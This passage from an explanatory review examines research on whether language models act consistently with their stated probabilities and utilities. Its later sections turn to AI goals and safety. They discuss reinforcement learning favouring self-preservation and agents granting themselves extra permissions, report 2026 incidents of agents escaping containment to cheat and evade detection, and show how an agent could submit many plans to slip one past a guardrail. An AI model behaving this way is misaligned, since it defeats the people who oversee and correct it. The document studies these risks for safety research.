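A stated probability can fail the sufficiency test just because it is noisy. Suppose a model's answer for the same patient varies between 0.2 and 0.4 from one conversation to the next. Among the patients for whom it said 0.3, it will tend to diagnose those for whom it usually gives a higher figure. The diagnosis then adds information to the stated probability, even though the model does not systematically leave any belief out of its answers.

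Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore treat every answer as an imperfect measurement of one underlying belief, z. They tested nine models on three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each:

- whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease
- whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is secretly a werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result

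For each case, they put 16 separate prompts to the model. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. The other 13 asked for a decision. For each decision, the probability of acting follows

log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of z,

where α and β are constants fitted to that prompt. The model acts half the time when z is at a threshold that depends on α and β. With a threshold of 0.20 and β = 2, for example, it acts 16% of the time when z is 0.10 and 88% of the time when z is 0.40. With β = 10, these figures are almost 0 and almost 100%. An exact expected-utility maximiser would switch abruptly at the threshold.

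Smolin and Wilder then inferred z for new cases from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions ranked correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Allowing two underlying numbers instead of one made almost no difference. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Once z was known, the decisions of highly capable models carried little further information about the truth, with an average violation below 5% on a relative scale. This suggests that noise explains part of what Yamin and colleagues found, although the tasks and models differed.

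Concordance measures only the order of a model's predictions, so a high score doesn't show that the model acts at the right threshold. Smolin and Wilder checked the thresholds by giving the same decision problem in three forms. For example, someone who minimises expected loss would act at a probability of 20% or more if told to do so directly, if offered a bet that wins four points or loses one, or if told that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, which ranged from 5% to 33.3%, and the wording had little effect on it. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act when the problem was put in another form. Risk aversion could explain this, so it isn't necessarily irrational.

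The prompts included an instruction to reason before answering, so a capable model could write down an estimate, compare it with the threshold and act accordingly. It may do much the same in all 16 conversations. As with Potash's results, the agreement is therefore not evidence about next-token probabilities.

A model's reasoning also changes its belief. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. Differences between the passages typically explained about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case. Treating a model as having one fixed belief is therefore only an approximation, because part of the belief forms during the conversation.

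### Acting on overconfident estimates

A model can choose sensibly given its beliefs and still do badly because the beliefs are wrong. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine contracts to write short programs. The model earned $1 for each correct program and lost $1 for each incorrect one. The researchers arranged the tasks so that a model would succeed on about half, which made the expected profit from accepting every contract zero. Before each decision, the model stated its estimated chance of success.

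All the models were overconfident and remained so after repeated failures. Their decisions still fitted their estimates closely: they accepted nearly all contracts whose estimated chance of success was above some threshold and declined nearly all those below it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost no profit.

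Barkan and colleagues worked out a utility function for each model from its thresholds. If a model with wealth w is indifferent about a contract at probability p, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

With a threshold of 0.70 at w = 0, and the utility scale set so that u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, u(−1) is −2.33. Losing the first dollar therefore lowers utility by more than twice as much as gaining one raises it. By this measure, every model was risk-averse.

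The researchers also report that all the utility functions rise with wealth, as they should for a rational agent. But this follows from the method. Rearranging the equation gives

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)],

so if one extra dollar has positive value, so does every other, for any thresholds strictly between 0 and 1. The real evidence is that the models kept to a threshold at all. Even that was easier than in the experiments of Yamin and colleagues, because the models stated the probability and the decision in the same reply.

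The models' risk aversion is also uncertain, because inferring it assumes that they act on the probabilities they state. A risk-neutral model that states 0.70 but acts on a belief of 0.50 would use the same threshold. The instructions could also have contributed, since they told the models to maximise profit but decline any contract they weren't confident about.

### Preferences between lotteries

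Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked what models prefer instead of what they would do in a particular task. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that

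P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

matched the answers as closely as possible, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

These utilities described the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models had cyclic preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in fewer than 1% of triples, compared with the 25% expected from random preferences.

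The researchers then added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of −1, this lottery should have a utility of 0 for an expected-utility maximiser. The average gap between a lottery's measured utility and its expected utility shrank as models became more capable. The same trend appeared when models had to supply the probabilities themselves, for instance when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by individual candidates. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

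Forcing a choice between A and B makes these results look more orderly than the underlying answers. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair of outcomes in both orders and combine the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between any two outcomes. Combining the answers is a reasonable way to estimate an average preference, but it hides their dependence on order, which is one of the main signs that a model has no stable preference. The format also lacks an option for outcomes that are equally good or that the model can't compare.

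The preferences are also only stated. Choosing "A" has no consequences, and preferring one state of the world to another doesn't determine how a model will trade off risks in a medical decision. The open-ended questions partly address this objection, but the choices in them are still hypothetical.

A separate study, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), tests the axioms behind expected utility one by one. One axiom, independence, says that if you prefer lottery A to lottery B, you should still prefer A when both have the same chance of being replaced by a third lottery. Andrews reports that violations were widespread but models complied much better when they used more reasoning tokens.

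### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, measured the effects of order and wording. They asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between two gambles at a time, and compared the choices with those of an agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. They changed the order of the gambles, presented them as gains or losses, and either stated the probabilities or showed a list of past outcomes.

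The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are trained to reason at length, made choices that correlated at 0.86 to 1 with the payoff maximiser's. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was below 0.5. The order of the gambles and the presentation of gains and losses hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. Replacing the stated probabilities with past outcomes made the choices of all the leading models less like the payoff maximiser's, and the change was much larger for the conversational models.

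A model whose choices correlate weakly with a payoff maximiser's could still be maximising expected utility. Given a choice between $65 for certain and a 70% chance of $100, a payoff maximiser takes the gamble, which has an expected payoff of $70. An agent whose utility is the square root of the payoff takes the $65, because its utility is about 8.1 and the gamble's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The effects of order are stronger evidence against expected-utility maximisation, because no utility function over money can explain why the same gamble becomes less attractive when it comes second.

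The experiment tested a narrow range of gambles, all variations on three pairs that the researchers designed to resemble classic problems where people depart from expected payoff. People's choices correlated at only 0.14 with the payoff maximiser's. The experiment is strong evidence that the two groups of models differ on simple gambles, but weaker evidence about how reasoning models choose when they have to discover the options and stakes themselves.

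### Identifying the best action and choosing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a gap between reasoning and action in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models chose among buttons with different average rewards and had 50 attempts to maximise their total reward. A good strategy sometimes tries less familiar buttons. If red has averaged a reward of 0.5 over ten attempts and blue gave 0.4 on its only attempt, blue may well have the higher average, and enough attempts remain to test it.

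The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time. Even when it was correct, they still took the greedy action, the button with the best rewards so far, in 64% of cases. The Decoder's *Large language models often struggle with decision-making* instead reports that the models chose something other than the best action in 58% of these cases. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried only 65% of them on average.

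The greedy action often has the highest expected reward on the next attempt, so these models might have been maximising expected utility over too short a period. Even so, their choices didn't fit the task, which was to get the highest *total* reward, or their own reasoning, which had identified a better action. The smallest model also made choices that no sensible utility function explains. When the record of past attempts repeated one button many times, the model chose that button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time.

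Further training with rewards led the models to explore more and narrowed the gap between their reasoning and their actions. The models are small and date from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. The results still show that a model can write out correct reasoning and then choose an action that doesn't follow from it.

### When stated objectives don't govern choices

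A model's actions can also diverge from its objectives. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, returned to the four clinical tasks and estimated the penalty each model seemed to assign to a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral. They treated the model's stated probabilities as its beliefs and found the penalties that best explained its actions. They also asked the models directly what penalties they would use.

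The table shows how often a model's action was the best one given its stated probability and each set of costs. For the last column, the researchers put the model's own stated probability in the prompt and estimated the costs again.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its actions | Fitted costs, with its probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
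| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The reported costs predicted behaviour poorly. The fitted costs did better, partly because they were fitted to the actions. A model that nearly always defers will also match almost perfectly if we assume that deferring costs nothing. The last column is more informative. When GPT-5 with high reasoning could see its own estimate, it always acted consistently with a single set of costs. Its earlier inconsistency therefore seems to come mainly from not using that estimate when it decided in a separate conversation.

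When the models were told which costs to use, their fitted costs usually moved towards the instructed ones, but often not far enough or too far. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

The researchers put better probabilities in the prompt and predicted how much the models' decisions would improve, assuming that this would correct the models' beliefs and leave their utilities unchanged. The predicted improvements had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual ones. Once the prompt contained an explicit probability, the models behaved as if deferring had a lower utility. A division into belief and utility that describes a model's actions well under one prompt may therefore not predict its actions under another.

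These results are less favourable than those for GPT-5.6 Terra, which mostly followed instructed thresholds. They come from older models, which also had to weigh the penalty for a third option, deferral. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from progress in the models and how much from the task.

### Does agreement improve with capability?

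Sun and colleagues offer a way to find where the improvement comes from. They tell the model the losses and know the correct probability, so they can split the total excess loss into a part due to the stated belief and a part due to not acting on it. Suppose the correct probability of disease is 0.30, and the loss is 4 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. Treating the patient has an expected loss of 0.7, and not treating has an expected loss of 1.2. A model that states a probability of 0.15 should decide not to treat, by its own estimate. If it doesn't treat, its excess loss is 0.5, all due to the stated belief. If it treats anyway, it makes the right choice against its stated belief. The part due to the belief is still 0.5, but the part due to not acting on it is −0.5, so the total is zero.

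When GPT-5.5 reasoned before answering, its losses on the harder problems came mainly from inaccurate beliefs. Without reasoning, it often failed to act on its stated beliefs even on simple problems. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probability and asked only for the action, it reliably chose the best action with medium reasoning, and did so 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning.

Part of the apparent trend with capability comes from reasoning before acting. Ge and colleagues point to mathematical training as a related cause. When they compared versions of the same open model, such as Qwen2.5 7B, with and without this training, the version with it was much closer to the payoff maximiser. Larger models also tended to be closer than smaller ones, but a small reasoning model could come closer than a leading conversational one.

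When Sun and colleagues rewarded models only for their decisions, the decisions improved but the stated probabilities didn't, which suggests that the models had learned a shortcut to good decisions. Rewarding only accurate probabilities didn't reliably improve decisions either. Training on decisions and probabilities together improved both, but the gains depended on asking for answers in the same format as in training.

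The trend is well supported for single decisions where the prompt states the options and payoffs and the model can reason in writing. Evidence from many models and several methods supports it, and the best models come close to maximising expected utility given their stated beliefs. It hasn't been shown to hold for capable models in general. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were usually no better at predicting their own success, although Claude models were an exception. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had the largest gap between belief and action on heart disease. For long sequences of decisions, where a model must explore and deal with the results of its earlier choices, the clearest measurements of the gap come from small models that are now two years old.

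## What the claims imply about goals and safety

A model may come close to maximising expected utility in these experiments without having goals of its own. Whether it has them depends on whose utility it maximises and what that utility measures.

In the expected-utility assumption, the utility is a user's or researcher's score for a single response, and the formula does not include what happens afterwards. Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail, and a published "yes" could start a run on the bank. The usual calculation takes the probability of failure as given and picks the answer most likely to be correct. A system that chose its answers to make the bank fail would need a utility for the failure itself and a forecast of how each answer would affect it.

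The scores used in reward training also come from outside the language model. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing a reward model's scores with the language model's own values.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Any system, whether a chatbot or a falling rock, perfectly maximises some utility function, because we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever it does in each exact situation and 0 to everything else. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay about models trained to predict text, grants that "everything can be trivially modeled as a utility maximizer" but argues that a utility function is a poor explanation of these models.

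Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If a utility function can depend on every detail of every question, one can be found to fit any of the 2^1,000 possible sets of answers, so a perfect fit is uninformative. But if a researcher estimates a simpler utility function from 900 of the answers and it correctly predicts 95 of the other 100, it has captured a real pattern, since guessing would get only about 50 right.

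As with the descriptive reading of the expected-utility assumption, researchers have to fix the utility function in advance. It should also stay the same across contexts and depend on outcomes, not on the wording of the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues fitted one utility function to many of a model's choices and tested it on others, which meets much of this standard, but only for stated preferences.

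The experiments on beliefs and actions don't clearly show that models have goals of their own. A model that adjusts its decisions to the costs stated in the prompt is maximising a utility that someone else supplied. It may do this well, but if it readily switches to new costs, it doesn't seem to have a fixed utility of its own for those outcomes.

### Predictors that portray agents

*Simulators* describes a pretrained language model as a general rule for continuing text, and agents as characters that appear in the text. Given half a detective story, a model can write lines for both the murderer and the detective, whose aims conflict, and it can continue the story just as well if either dies.

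The main argument for this view is that pretraining does not teach a model to pursue particular outcomes. The network predicts text that already exists, and nobody evaluates the effects of its predictions. It therefore gets no reward for making future text easier to predict or for preventing anyone from switching it off.

A good predictor that reads "My lucky number is" will spread its probability over many numbers. An agent that wanted to predict the whole page well might instead put all its probability on "seven, seven, seven", because the rest of the page would then be easy to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls a predictor "myopic" if it ignores such advantages and makes each prediction as accurate as possible.

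*Simulators* adds that a single utility function describes the training text badly. Different writers want incompatible things and rarely act optimally, and some tokens, such as the year in a date, aren't part of anyone's plan.

These arguments concern what training rewards, but a network could learn something else. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists possibilities ranging from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power. It warns that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, we can't rule out any behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

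A model that only predicts text could still be dangerous. If a prompt makes a power-seeking AI the most likely author of the next passage, an accurate predictor will produce what that AI would write. If that text is a plan and other software carries it out, the harm is the same whether or not the predictor has goals.

### Training on results

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also expresses doubt that the predictor view still fits models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that reinforcement learning produces goal-seeking behaviour. When the reward depends on the results of a model's actions, training favours actions that produce the rewarded results, and larger models that train for longer become better at finding those actions.

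Some actions help with almost any task. Suppose a software agent completes 60% of its tasks normally, but 70% if it first gives itself extra permissions. Rewarding completed tasks will then teach it to acquire permissions, although nobody asked for that. Bengio expects staying in operation to be useful in the same way, and thinks imitating human writing may reinforce the tendency towards self-preservation, since it is a common theme there. As evidence of the general problem, Bengio cites incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to evade detection.

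Bengio stresses that words such as "seek" are shorthand for a system behaving *as if* it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. This description may fail outside training, because a network can earn rewards through many separate habits that never add up to one goal. The incidents don't show whether the agents have goals, since an agent that cheats could be following a habit that earned rewards, imitating people who cheat, or pursuing a goal.

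Better evidence would come from changing the role a prompt gives the model. If the model resists being switched off in every role, such as assistant or weather forecaster, a stable goal becomes more plausible. The predictor view better explains resistance that appears only in some roles.

The two views are partly compatible, since one mainly concerns pretraining and the other concerns what happens later. The Bayesian claim doesn't support one view over the other, because both a predictor and an agent could have Bayesian beliefs.

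### A Bayesian predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a system called Scientist AI that would have Bayesian beliefs but no goals. The paper defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this definition, training a classifier with log loss doesn't give it a goal, but counting one class twice as heavily in the loss does.

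Scientist AI would have two parts. One would generate theories about how the world works, in proportion to their posterior probability. The other would use those theories to approximate the posterior predictive answer to any question. People could use the system for research, or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when they are too likely to cause harm.

The proposal relies on Bayesian averaging to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two theories are equally probable given the data. One gives an action a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and the other gives it no chance. The Bayesian forecast is 10%, so a guardrail with a risk threshold below 10% would block the action. A model trained in the ordinary way might settle on the second theory, and the guardrail would then allow the action.

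Once the prior and the data are fixed, Bayesian inference gives each question a single right answer, unless the question assumes something with zero probability. A system that gives this answer cannot choose answers for their effects. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring a system's answers closer to the Bayesian ones.

They also rely on a prior that favours short theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so a theory that needs ten extra bits to encode a hidden agenda starts out 1,024 times less likely. The evidence in a large dataset can easily outweigh this penalty, so the prior helps only if the agenda doesn't improve the theory's predictions.

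Scientist AI needs more than a Bayesian predictor of text, because such a predictor would reproduce common mistakes such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes recording the observation as "someone wrote that Sydney is the capital" and treating the claim that Sydney is the capital as a separate hypothesis, to which the system assigns its own probability. Evidence that current language models approximate Bayesian inference about text is therefore of little help in judging whether Scientist AI would work.

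### Steering with accurate forecasts

A forecast can influence the event it describes, and several different forecasts may then be correct. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives the example of a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. If a system announces a probability between 25% and 75% that the number will go up, that becomes the true probability. The system could announce 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but would keep the number close to 10.

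The paper's main safeguard is "consequence invariance", which means training must never favour a predictor because of what its predictions cause. Training could still teach the system to predict consequences. In the example, up and down are interchangeable. A predictor that respects this symmetry and announces 75% at 5 must announce 25% at −5, so it can't steer the number towards 10, which would require announcing 75% at both.

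The paper acknowledges that such a predictor could still steer the number towards 0. It requires only the training process to have the symmetry, because an imperfect predictor's ordinary errors will break the symmetry. When several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, separate software would choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the risk of a chosen disaster above a set limit despite the guardrail:

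P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small, and neither can be calculated in practice. The case for a small C is that training contains no signal that rewards causing harm, and the case for a small R is that a major disaster would require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a disaster requires a guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users of a mental-health chatbot. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000.

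The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and the paper presents this figure only as an illustration. Errors in a neural network can easily share a cause. If a network learned to underestimate one kind of manipulation, it could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar loss, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

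### If the forecasts are Bayesian only on average

The paper assumes that, with enough training, the system's forecasts approach the Bayesian ones on nearly all the questions it receives in use. It acknowledges that some rare questions may still get overconfident answers. Such errors might be acceptable in everyday forecasting, but a guardrail may face an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will allow. If a guardrail misses one harmful plan in 10,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 10,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An agent that looked for the guardrail's weaknesses could succeed in far fewer attempts.

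In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks and suggest stricter thresholds where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. The guarantee in the 2026 paper does not cover adversarial questions.

Unfamiliar data could cause errors even without an adversary. The small transformers that closely matched Bayesian forecasts also kept predicting as if the rules of a sequence were fixed, even after those rules had changed. A guardrail with this weakness could give a confident but wrong estimate of a new kind of risk. Exact Bayesian inference could also fail if the data contained too little evidence of the danger, and the 2026 paper leaves this problem open.

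### Honesty where nobody can check

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions about the weather. They can reward correct answers about temperature and rainfall, but they can't observe whether the sun was shining. An honest system would do well on the questions about temperature and rainfall, but so would a system that predicts which answers the developers would judge to be true. The two might differ only on questions about sunshine, where the developers can't tell which is right.

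Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. They say their results also apply to Scientist AI. The theorem does not rule out a high probability of success. It concerns strategies that have no preference between equally capable systems, so a strong enough preference for simple explanations might avoid the problem.

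The disagreement then depends on whether honest answers are simpler to produce than answers that people would accept. Bengio and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think they are, since one fact can explain what many different people write. They also propose making the system state its reasons as explicit claims with consistent probabilities, so that people could inspect them. But they concede that this solves the problem only partly, because a network might have knowledge that it can't put into words.

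### Progress and remaining risks

Scientist AI is still under development. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for separating facts from what people have written, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. In July 2026, LawZero, which is developing the system, announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the system's core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

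Even a successful predictor could become part of an agent. According to the 2025 proposal, someone could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to achieve a goal and have other software carry out the answers. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.
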